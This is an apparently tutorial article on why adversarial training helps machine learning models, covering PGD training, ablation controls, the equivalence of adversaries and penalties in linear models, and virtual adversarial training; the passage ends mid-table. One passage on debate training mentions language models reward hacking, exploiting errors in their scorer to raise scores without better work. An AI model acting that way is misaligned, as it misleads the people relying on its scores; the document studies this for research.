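# Why Adversarial Training Helps: Separating the Adversary from Other Causes

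## What adversarial training changes and how controls separate the causes

Adversarial training is a machine learning method in which a model learns from inputs, perturbations or arguments that an opponent has chosen to make it fail. The opponent is usually automated. It may be a search procedure that changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, a second model that writes attacks, or a critic that argues against the model's answers before a judge. The method developed in image classification in the 2010s. Researchers now also use it on language models, partly to make them harder to attack and partly in the hope of improving their performance on ordinary tasks.

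Suppose an office trains its spam filter on a year of ordinary mail. Every evening after that, a colleague rewords known spam until some of it gets past the current filter, then adds those messages to the next day's training set. If the filter is better after a month, the colleague's search for weak spots may be the reason. But the filter has also seen more spam, with more odd spellings, and has gone through thirty extra rounds of training. A colleague who misspelled words at random might have done just as well. To find out, the office would have to repeat the month without the search, keeping everything else the same.

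### The objective and one training step

The standard formulation for classifiers comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training looks for weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and f_θ is the function they define. The input is x (for an image, a long list of pixel values), and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label, and E is the average over the data. The adversary adds the perturbation δ to the input. Its size, ‖δ‖, is the largest change to any single pixel in the ℓ∞ norm, or the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change in the ℓ2 norm. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the adversary may use. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a perturbation within the budget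 can cause on each example, and training adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. When ε = 0, the inner maximum disappears and the formula describes ordinary training.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the move

x′ ← Π( x′ + a · sign(∇L) )

where x′ is the altered input, a the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π the projection that brings x′ back within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and seven steps of size 2.

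In each training step, the program draws a batch of images and shifts every pixel by a random amount of at most 8. It then runs the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than 8 away from its original value, the program sets it back to the limit. The program repeats this process until it has made seven moves. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 that starts at 103, and whose gradient stays positive, goes to 105, then 107, then 108 instead of 109, and stays there. After the seventh move, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and updates the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images. The next time the same image comes up, the search starts from a new random point and the network has different weights.

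Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this use of the gradient at the worst point, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

The quality of the search matters a good deal. When training used a single large step instead of repeated ones, at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD. An experiment with an adversary may therefore show no effect simply because its adversary was poor.

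### What arrives with the adversary

The step above differs from an ordinary one in several ways at once. The word "adversarial" refers to the direction of the perturbation, which the search chooses from within the budget to raise the loss. But a perturbation in any direction also adds noise to the input, and noise is a form of regularisation, meaning any pressure in training that favours smoother or simpler solutions beyond fitting the data. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop, who showed that Gaussian noise on the inputs amounts to an extra penalty in the loss. Adversarial training could therefore help a network through noise alone, even if the search contributed nothing.

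Often the loss changes too. The method of Miyato and colleagues adds a consistency term, which penalises the model for changing its output when its input moves from x to x + δ. The term needs no labels, so the model can also learn from unlabelled examples. It also works with random perturbations, so some of its benefit may come from enforcing consistency rather than from the choice of δ. Other methods mix losses. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked text, with a weight of 0.2 or 0.5 on the attacked part.

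Adversarial training also requires more computation. An update with seven search steps takes eight gradient computations, while an ordinary update takes one. The consistency term of Miyato and colleagues requires less computation because one search step was usually enough, but a full update still takes three rounds of backpropagation (K + 2 rounds for K search steps).

An opponent that writes text or picks cases also changes the training material. A model can learn from difficult cases whether or not it competes over them. Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, separates exposure to hard, adversarially selected cases from the competition itself.

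Debate training changes the most things at once. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one language model both as a generator that solves mathematics problems and as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model judges the solution, and its verdict supplies the reward. The judge reads only the solution in the baseline but also reads the critique in the debate, which may help it decide better even if the critic isn't trained to win. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and used only about half of each batch to train the generator. Either change could make the generator learn more slowly, which by itself could delay problems that appear late in training.

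### The control runs and their limits

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, which are runs that remove one change at a time. They cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of improvements credited to new network architectures actually came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training. For adversarial training, the useful ablations are the following.

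| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation under test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | Keeps the data, the other loss terms and the computation, and takes out the opponent | The rest of the package produces the gain | If the gain disappears: whether the opponent's choices mattered, or whether any noise or any second speaker would have done |
| Random perturbation of equal size | Replaces the worst-case δ with a random one of the same norm | Noise is enough | If the random run does worse: whether its direction was wrong or its effect on the model merely too weak |
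| Frozen adversary | Keeps the opponent but stops its learning | A fixed opponent is enough | If the frozen run does worse: whether the opponent needed to adapt, or was poor from the start |
| Explicit regulariser | Replaces the opponent with a penalty, for instance on the model's sensitivity to its input | Smoothness is enough | If the penalty does worse: whether a better penalty, or a better weight on it, would close the gap |
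| Matched computation | Gives the comparison run the same number of updates or gradient computations | Longer or costlier training is enough | Which part of the adversarial run made good use of the computation |

Kim's experiment is a no-adversary control in this sense. The comparison run used similar computation and differed by design only in lacking the live adversary and the reward for surviving its attack. Kim found no reliable benefit from competition. The opponent may have been too weak to teach anything, so Kim repeated the comparison with an opponent that received the student's latest weights in every round, and again found no reliable benefit. The samples contained only tens of arguments, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

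A random-perturbation control is easy to interpret when the random run does as well as the adversarial one. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports such a case for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers that cite one another. Across seven datasets, random and adversarial perturbations raised accuracy by comparable amounts, so noise appears to be enough to improve ordinary accuracy on those tasks.

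Freezing an adversary does not always isolate the effect of its learning. In Kim's main experiments, the opponent was a frozen copy of the student, replaced from time to time, which falls between a fixed opponent and one that keeps learning. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better in preliminary runs than the baseline without a critic, and conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. However, their frozen critics were models accessed through an API, and may have differed from the trained critic in ability and style as well as in not learning. A frozen copy of the same critic would be a better test.

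The difficulty with an explicit regulariser is choosing the right penalty. For linear models, the penalty can be derived exactly. For deep networks, the derivation by Miyato and colleagues uses an approximation for small ε, so a penalty that matches the adversary at small ε may not match it at large ε.

Whether two training runs used equal computation depends on whether it is measured in updates or in gradient computations. Elimadi gave the standard and adversarial models the same starting checkpoint, the same billion tokens in the same order, and the same 1,908 updates, so differences in data or in the number of updates cannot explain the results. But the adversarial models used more gradient computations, because only they went through a ten-step attack on each batch, so extra computation remains a possible cause. Noise does too, because the comparison included six adversarial models and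 one standard model but no arm trained with random noise. Giving the standard model extra updates to equalize computation would introduce another difference, because it would see more text or the same text more often.

### Why equal size is not equal strength

In high dimensions, random perturbations are much less effective than worst-case ones at changing a classifier's label. Near a flat decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, the shortest way across is perpendicular to the surface, and a worst-case perturbation takes it. A random perturbation in d dimensions is almost parallel to the surface, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing across, so it must be about √d times as long to change the label.

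In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this relation for linear classifiers, up to constants and with high probability. They extended it to curved boundaries with small curvature. In their example with photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, √d is about 400. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 dimensions, so √d is about 55.

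Random perturbations with the same norm as adversarial ones differ from them in direction and also affect the model much less. If a control run with such perturbations fails to produce robustness, the result is good evidence that noise of that size is not enough, but weak evidence that direction matters apart from strength. Scaling the noise up doesn't solve this, because at several hundred times the length the noise is plainly visible and the model trains on degraded images. Fawzi and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, a worst-case search inside a random subspace of m dimensions. The perturbation then needs to be only √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted worst case, which is ten times as long when m is one per cent of d. A series of runs with growing m would move gradually from random to adversarial perturbations, and would be more informative than either end alone.

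### Why each arm needs its own tuning

Random and adversarial perturbations differ so much in their effect that settings that suit one arm may cripple the other. Miyato and colleagues therefore tuned the random arm separately in an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A random perturbation points in a new direction each time, and the resulting gradients were up to three times as noisy, relative to their size, as the adversarial ones. The researchers averaged nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the noise by a factor of three. They also searched for the best weight on the random arm's consistency term, which was 7, compared with 1 in the adversarial arm. The random arm still generalised less well. Because it had its own weight and less noise, poor tuning is a much less likely explanation than it would have been at a weight of 1.

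*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the published settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and three values of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Changing only the weight decay, from 0.0001 to 0.0005, raised one network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 49.5% to 56.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary images went from 85.9% to 86.1%. That gain of about seven points under attack is larger than those reported for many new methods. Pang and colleagues also cite benchmarks in which stopping plain PGD training early matched the gains of almost all proposed improvements.

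The setting barely changed ordinary accuracy, so a researcher who tuned both arms on unattacked images would have had no reason to prefer one value over the other, and could have lost the seven points in either arm without noticing. Each arm needs its own search on held-out data, with similar effort, optimizing the outcome being compared.

### Which outcome improved

The claim that adversarial training helps can refer to several measurements, including clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated budget. These two can move in opposite directions. With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3% but raised robust accuracy to 45.8% against a twenty-step PGD attack.

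Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack. A model can also score well because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack's search. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that classifiers trained by reinforcement learning kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, where conventionally trained ones kept about 5%. But AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, can find harmful directions even when gradients are unreliable. Some of that 51-point difference therefore comes from PGD being weak against such models, and a study that credited all of it to robustness would overstate the gain it was trying to explain.

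For language models, the outcome may be answer quality or resistance to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in whatever scores it, raising its score without improving its work. Kim measured answer quality by having a judge model compare arguments without labels showing which system wrote them. Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts agreed with the known answers during training, and counted a decline as hacking. Debate raised the generator's peak accuracy by about two percentage points and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than the baseline did. A control that explained the accuracy gain might not explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer.

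The choice of outcome can change the conclusion about what caused an improvement. Suppose, for example, that a team's ordinary image classifier has 86% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The team adopts a new recipe with a PGD adversary, more varied photographs and a longer training schedule, and both accuracies rise. It then runs a control that removes the adversary but keeps the same photographs and amount of computation.

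| Invented figures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe with the adversary | 90% | 50% |
| New recipe without the adversary | 90% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 test images, both models get 900 right without an attack. Under attack, the model trained with the adversary gets 500 right and the one trained without it gets 10. The four-point gain in clean accuracy came from the photographs and the longer training, not the adversary, but 49 of the 50 points of robust accuracy depend on the adversary. The adversary would therefore look useless in a paper that reported only clean accuracy and indispensable in one that reported only robust accuracy. The team needs a third run, with random noise in place of the adversary and the same perturbation budget, to test whether noise would have provided some of those 49 points.

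## Linear models, where the adversary becomes a penalty

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. The inner maximum of adversarial training is intractable for a deep network, but for a linear classifier it can be solved in one line of algebra and becomes a penalty on the weights. Random noise becomes a different penalty on the weights, so linear models allow an exact comparison between the adversary and its random-perturbation control.

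### The worst case in one line

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let w be the vector of weights. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. An adversary that may change each coordinate of x by at most ε changes the margin by

y(w·δ) = y·w₁δ₁ + y·w₂δ₂ + … + y·w_dδ_d

Every term depends on a different coordinate of δ, so the adversary can minimise each one separately. Setting δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ) makes each term equal to −ε|wᵢ|, the lowest value within the budget. The terms add up to −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training against this adversary is therefore the same as training on the original inputs after subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin.

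*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this sum to explain why tiny perturbations do so much damage. With n weights of average size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. The paper's logistic regression model, a linear classifier that converts the total into a probability, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. The worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error rate to 99%.

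Regression works the same way, except that the model predicts a number and the residual r is the target minus the prediction. The adversary can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction and picks the one that increases the error, so the squared-error loss becomes (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)². *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro et al., 2023) proves a general version, in which the penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the adversary. Limiting each coordinate of the perturbation gives ‖w‖₁, and limiting its Euclidean length gives ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of the weights.

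If the adversary is replaced with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, the new residual is r − w·δ, and its square is r² − 2r(w·δ) + (w·δ)². The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last term averages to σ²‖w‖₂². The expected loss is therefore r² + σ²‖w‖₂², which is the objective of ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularisation. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the counterpart for neural networks, where small input noise adds its variance times the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. In a linear model those derivatives are the weights and all higher derivatives are zero, so the formula holds for noise of any size.

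### A worked comparison

Suppose a regression model has 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01, ε is 0.03, and the residual on some example is 0.5. Then ‖w‖₁ is 100, the adversary shifts the output by 3, and the squared error rises from 0.5² = 0.25 to 3.5² = 12.25.

If the sign of each 0.03 change is chosen by coin toss, the effects on the output mostly cancel. Since ‖w‖₂² is 1, the output shift has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.0009 = 0.2509. The adversary changes each coordinate by the same amount but shifts the output by 100 times this standard deviation, a factor of √d, as in the result of Fawzi and colleagues.

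The penalties also favour different weights. Suppose that one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, with the same residual of 0.5.

| Loss on the example | 10,000 weights of 0.01 | One weight of 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random change of ±0.03 in each coordinate | 0.2509 | 0.2509 |
| Adversary limited to 0.03 in each coordinate | 12.25 | 0.2809 |
| Adversary limited to a Euclidean length of 3 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

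Noise harms the two models equally. The adversary with a limit on each coordinate harms the first model far more, so training against it pushes a model to rely on few inputs. Training against the adversary with a Euclidean budget does not have this effect. That adversary's budget of 3 equals the length of the random perturbation, and the harm from each depends on the same norm of the weights, but the adversary is far stronger than the noise.

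Both the adversary and random noise act as regularisers here, but the noise is a much weaker one and sometimes of a different kind. If the gain disappears when a control run replaces the adversary with random perturbations, regularisation may still have caused the gain.

### A penalty inside the loss

The adversarial penalty also differs from the penalties that statisticians usually add to a loss. Multiplied out, the regression loss is

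r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

Lasso, a standard method for finding models with few non-zero weights, adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error, and the researcher fixes λ in advance. The middle term above has the same form, but with 2ε|r| in place of λ, so it penalizes the weights more when the model's error is larger. In the example with 10,000 equal weights, the three terms are 0.25, 3 and 9. With a residual of 2, they would be 4, 12 and 9.

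A good λ for lasso depends on how noisy the targets are, which the researcher rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues obtained a comparable guarantee on prediction error for adversarial training, using a budget that doesn't depend on the noise level. The budget doesn't need retuning because noisier targets leave larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty.

In classification, the penalty can shrink almost to nothing when margins are large. The logistic loss on a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from m inside the loss. Suppose it subtracts 3. An example with an ordinary margin of 3 ends up at 0, where the loss rises with ‖w‖₁ at a rate of 0.5ε. An example with an ordinary margin of 10 ends up at 7, where the rate is about 0.0009ε. An L1 penalty added outside the loss rises at the same rate in both cases, so Goodfellow and colleagues regard it as more pessimistic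 than adversarial training. They also point out that the adversarial penalty won't always shrink. A model too simple to reach large margins fits the data even worse with an adversary than without one.

The difference mattered when they tried to replace the adversary with an L1 penalty in a multilayer network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on handwritten digits. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. They attribute this to the penalty overestimating what an adversary can do to a deep network. As a control for explicit regularisation, the experiment is evidence against this one penalty but only weak evidence against regularisation in general.

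### When it matches lasso or ridge, and when it fits the data exactly

Averaged over the training set, the middle term is 2ε‖w‖₁ times the average of |r|. Suppose that all targets are positive, every input variable averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then no residual is negative, and because the predictions average zero, the average of |r| equals the average target, which is constant. The middle term no longer depends on the residuals, and the adversary's penalty is a fixed multiple of ‖w‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that under these conditions the solution for an adversary with a limit on each coordinate is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no formula gives that λ. By the same reasoning, a Euclidean budget leads to ridge regression.

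For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, an approximate version of the result holds without the conditions on the targets and the weights. On a standard data set of ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, lasso and adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable coefficients as the penalty grew.

When a model has more weights than training examples, ridge regression and lasso leave some training error at any positive λ. Adversarial training fits every example exactly if the training inputs are linearly independent and the budget is below a certain threshold. Its solution then has the smallest weight norm of all the exact fits.

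A training set with one example shows why. Let the input have length 1, let the target be 1, and let a be the model's prediction. The smallest weights that produce a have length |a|, so an adversary with a Euclidean budget ε makes the loss (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². For a between 0 and 1, the sum inside the square equals 1 − (1 − ε)a. If ε is below 1, the sum is smallest at a = 1, an exact fit. If ε is above 1, it is smallest at a = 0, where the model ignores its input. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa² instead, which gives a = 1/(1 + λ). As λ grows, this moves smoothly from 1 towards 0, but it reaches neither at any positive λ. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same abrupt switch to exact fitting, at the budget their theorem predicts.

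Below the threshold, the model still fits the training targets exactly, including their errors, and the adversary only determines which of the many exact fits is selected. Halving the budget doesn't change that selection. With a Euclidean budget, the selected fit is the one that gradient descent on the squared error finds without an adversary when it starts from zero weights. A no-adversary control would therefore produce the same model, and a researcher might conclude that the adversary is useless in general when the budget was too small. The selected fit may also be a poor one. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat from 1,000 genetic features, adversarial training with a per-coordinate limit and a well-chosen budget did much better than the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₁. The gap closed as they added features.

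The equivalence between noise and ridge regression holds only on average over endless draws of noise. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, trained on a set number of noisy copies of each example. The analysis, which relies partly on a conjecture checked in simulations, yields a weighted ridge penalty only as the number of copies grows without limit. With ten copies, for example, a network with more than ten times as many features as training examples can fit all the noisy copies exactly. A control run that stores a few noisy copies is therefore regularised differently from one that draws fresh noise at every step.

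### Deep networks and the operator norm

A network of ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides its input space into cells and computes a linear function within each. The Jacobian J at an input x is the matrix of that function. It gives the change in each output per unit change in each input, and its operator norm is the largest change in the outputs that an input change of size 1 can produce. If the network has a single output, J is one row of weights w, and when the limit on the input change applies to each coordinate, the operator norm is ‖w‖₁ again.

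Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend the linear result to such networks. Each PGD step multiplies the perturbation by J to find how the outputs move, then multiplies the result by the transpose of J to obtain a more damaging perturbation. The power method, a standard procedure for finding the largest singular value of a matrix, does the same. Roth and colleagues prove that the two procedures coincide when all perturbations within the budget stay inside one cell, the attack's step size goes to infinity, and the adversary maximises the distance between the outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs. The last condition describes a consistency term, so the proof does not cover the usual attack on the classification loss.

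Within one cell, noise penalises the sum of the squared singular values of J, while a Euclidean adversary penalises the largest one. For CIFAR-10, with ten outputs and 3,072 inputs, J has at most ten non-zero singular values. The average squared change in the outputs from noise is therefore at most 10/3,072, or about a third of one per cent, of the squared change from a worst-case perturbation of the same length. Outside linear models, Bishop's formula for noise also contains a second-derivative term, which Bishop showed drops out at the minimum when the noise is small and the data set is large. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) also drops this term, by assuming that the network fits its training points.

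Roth and colleagues tested the link on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer network and a Euclidean budget of 1.75. They compared adversarial training with two explicit penalties, both tuned to roughly match its clean accuracy. One penalised the largest singular value of J at each training image, and the other penalised the largest singular values of the weight matrices, regardless of the image.

| Training of the seven-layer network | Clean accuracy | Robustness to a ten-step attack |
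|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | High |
| Penalty on J at each image | 84.6% | As high as with adversarial training |
| Penalty on the weight matrices | 80.4% | No clear gain over ordinary training |

The experiment supports the claim that the adversary helps by lowering the network's greatest sensitivity around real images, whatever procedure finds it. It does not prove that regularisation is enough, because the successful penalty also relies on a search at every image. That search takes ten rounds of the power method, as much computation as the attack. The version that Roth and colleagues found more stable finds the most sensitive direction v and penalises the change in the outputs between x and x + εv, which is close to training on an adversarial example. The penalty that involves no search at the images failed.

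The approximation holds well beyond a single cell in adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training made the network nearly linear throughout the perturbation budget. Ordinary networks deviated from linearity at much smaller perturbations.

### How the penalty acts during training

Even when adversarial training and a fixed penalty lead to the same solution, the weights may follow different paths to it during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derived the path for adversarial training in squared-error regression with a Euclidean budget. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs from a single population, a new example at every update, an exact adversary and a very large number of dimensions.

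Let s be the root-mean-square residual. For Gaussian residuals the average of |r| is √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s, so the average adversarial loss is s² + 1.6εs‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂². Following its gradient amounts to ridge regression with a changing learning rate and a changing penalty. With q for the ratio ‖w‖₂/s and γ for the learning rate that the researcher set,

effective learning rate = γ(1 + 0.8εq)

effective ridge penalty = (ε² + 0.8ε/q) / (1 + 0.8εq)

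With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.1, when the errors are large and the weights small, the effective penalty is 0.80 and the learning rate is almost unchanged. When the errors have shrunk and q = 10, the penalty is 0.01 and the learning rate is 1.8γ. If q converges, the final weights are the ridge solution for the final penalty. A ridge control with that penalty would reach the same weights, but the two runs could be at quite different stages after the same number of updates. Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights keep approaching the adversarial optimum, whereas such a rate exists for ordinary least squares with noiseless targets.

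*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies classification by logistic regression, with an adversary that can change each coordinate of an input by at most ε. It assumes gradient descent on the whole data set and robustly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right under every allowed perturbation. The loss can then approach zero with or without an adversary, but the weights may grow in different directions. Researchers call the tendency of training to reach one solution among many its implicit bias. Ordinary training approaches the direction with the largest margin on the worst example, while adversarial training approaches the direction that maximizes this margin minus ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. Earlier work had proved the adversarial result only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension, and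 this paper proves it for any constant step size.

One of their data sets shows the difference with two examples of the same class, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and ε = ¼. In ordinary training, the weights approach the direction (0.89, 0.45), which uses both features. In adversarial training, they approach (1, 0), because the adversary can reduce the first example's second feature to zero. The penalty on examples with large margins fades, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, but the data's influence on the weights fades too, and the adversary still determines the final direction.

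Adversarial training can converge extremely slowly. On a fixed data set, the adversarial loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t updates. But for any sufficiently long training run, Feng and Paudice construct a robustly separable, one-example data set on which the final loss is still above a fixed constant, whatever constant step size is used. The example has one large input and many inputs smaller than ε. The penalty pushes the weights on the small inputs towards zero, but each step overshoots, and together these weights keep the loss high. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, after some point the loss only falls. An adversarial run can therefore be much further from its final solution than its control is after the same number of updates.

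Feng and Paudice have no comparable theorem for realistic networks, but they measured sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss as the weights change, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size η, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value. With an adversary, it rose and then gradually fell. A run with small random perturbations, which disturb a network far less than adversarial ones, resembled ordinary training.

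### Objective or regularisation

For a linear model, the adversarial objective and the regularised objective are the same function, so a gain cannot be attributed to one rather than the other. A researcher could remove the adversary, subtract ε‖w‖₁ from the margins and obtain the same model. For some linear problems, adversarial training is also regularisation in a stricter sense. In *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) study how to reconstruct a signal, such as an image, from indirect and noisy measurements. They show for simple linear methods that adversarial training is a convergent regularisation, which means that the reconstruction approaches the exact solution as the measurement noise vanishes.

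The adversary's choices still determine which penalty arises, and the perturbations must be updated as the weights change. Suppose a researcher freezes the perturbations computed for an early set of weights, whose signs form the vector s. The margin then falls by ε(w·s) instead of ε‖w‖₁, so a weight that switches sign raises the margin instead of lowering it. Because the frozen perturbations depend on the label, the model can learn to predict the label from them, which doesn't help on clean inputs. This frozen-adversary control would fail even though the live adversary is only a penalty.

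The equivalence is exact only when the model is linear in the input that the adversary changes. Kernel machines are linear in a transformed version of the input, so the equivalence fails when the adversary acts on the original input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) points out that the usual finite formula for the solution is then no longer guaranteed, and uses an approximation for small ε. In deep networks, the penalty approximates the adversary less well as ε grows beyond the region where the network is nearly linear. The derivation does not apply to an opponent that writes a prompt or argues before a judge, because there is no vector δ whose norm can be limited.

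## Adversarial and random perturbations in image classification

Nobody can write an exact formula for the adversary's penalty in a deep image classifier, so researchers have compared adversarial and random perturbations by training networks on each. The comparisons below concern clean accuracy. Most date from 2014 to 2023, and their networks are small by current standards.

### The first comparison with noise

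Goodfellow and colleagues presented adversarial training as both a defence and a regulariser that reduces mistakes on ordinary test images. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, changing every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Clean and attacked images each contributed half of the training loss. On MNIST, this lowered a network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the improvement was ten images and could be due to chance. A larger network had an error rate of 1.14% without the adversary and 0.78% with it, averaged over five runs. However, the researchers also changed the rule for when to stop training in the adversarial runs, using the error on attacked validation images, so the adversary may not account for the whole improvement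 of 36 images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" predicts that random noise will be an inefficient substitute for adversarial perturbations, because a random perturbation often leaves the loss unchanged or even lowers it. The controls were two networks, one trained with a random change of +ε or −ε in each pixel and the other with changes drawn evenly from the range −ε to +ε. They misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, respectively, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without perturbations and 17.9% for the adversarially trained one.

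Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that noise did not reproduce the regularising effect, but they report error rates for the noise-trained networks only on attacked images. These figures support the claim that noise doesn't produce robust accuracy. They don't show whether noise would have lowered the clean error rate as much as the adversary did.

### How virtual adversarial training finds a direction

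Miyato and colleagues ran a fuller comparison with their method, virtual adversarial training (VAT). VAT looks for the perturbation of length ε that most changes the model's predicted class probabilities, whether or not the prediction becomes wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let D(r) be the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + r.

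VAT starts its search slightly away from the image, because D has its minimum of zero at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. VAT draws a random vector d of length 1, moves the image by a millionth of d, and computes the gradient of D at that point. It then rescales this gradient to length ε and uses it as the perturbation.

The calculation works because D is approximately quadratic near zero:

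D(r) ≈ ½ r·Hr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D. The gradient at a small multiple of d is therefore proportional to Hd. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive, and repeating the multiplication, which is called power iteration, brings d ever closer to that direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, and H multiplies the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 1. A random start of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (60, 0.8), which after rescaling to length 1 is about (0.9999, 0.013). One iteration has almost found the answer. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, one, two and four iterations gave error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%, so a more thorough search brought no further gain.

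After the search, VAT adds D(r) to the loss as a consistency term. It holds the prediction at x fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction at x + r closer to it. Because the model's own prediction serves as a "virtual" label, neither the search nor the penalty needs the correct label. In a two-dimensional demonstration with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the penalty was highest where the decision boundary ran through a cluster of points. Training moved the boundary out of the clusters, and the model assigned the few known labels to the points around them.

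### Removing the search

Miyato and colleagues used random perturbation training (RPT) as a control. RPT omits the power iteration and perturbs the image by εd, but keeps the consistency term and the unlabelled images. Comparing against RPT therefore isolates the effect of the perturbation's direction much better than comparing against ordinary training would.

For small ε, VAT penalises sensitivity in the worst direction, while RPT penalises the average over all directions, which is far smaller. The Jacobian penalties for a Euclidean adversary and for noise differ in much the same way. A larger weight on the random term can make up for its smaller size, but the term still spreads the smoothing over all directions.

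Each row below compares the test error rates of both methods on the same network. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Miyato and colleagues report results without a consistency term only for the fully labelled data.

| Data and number of labels | No consistency term | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
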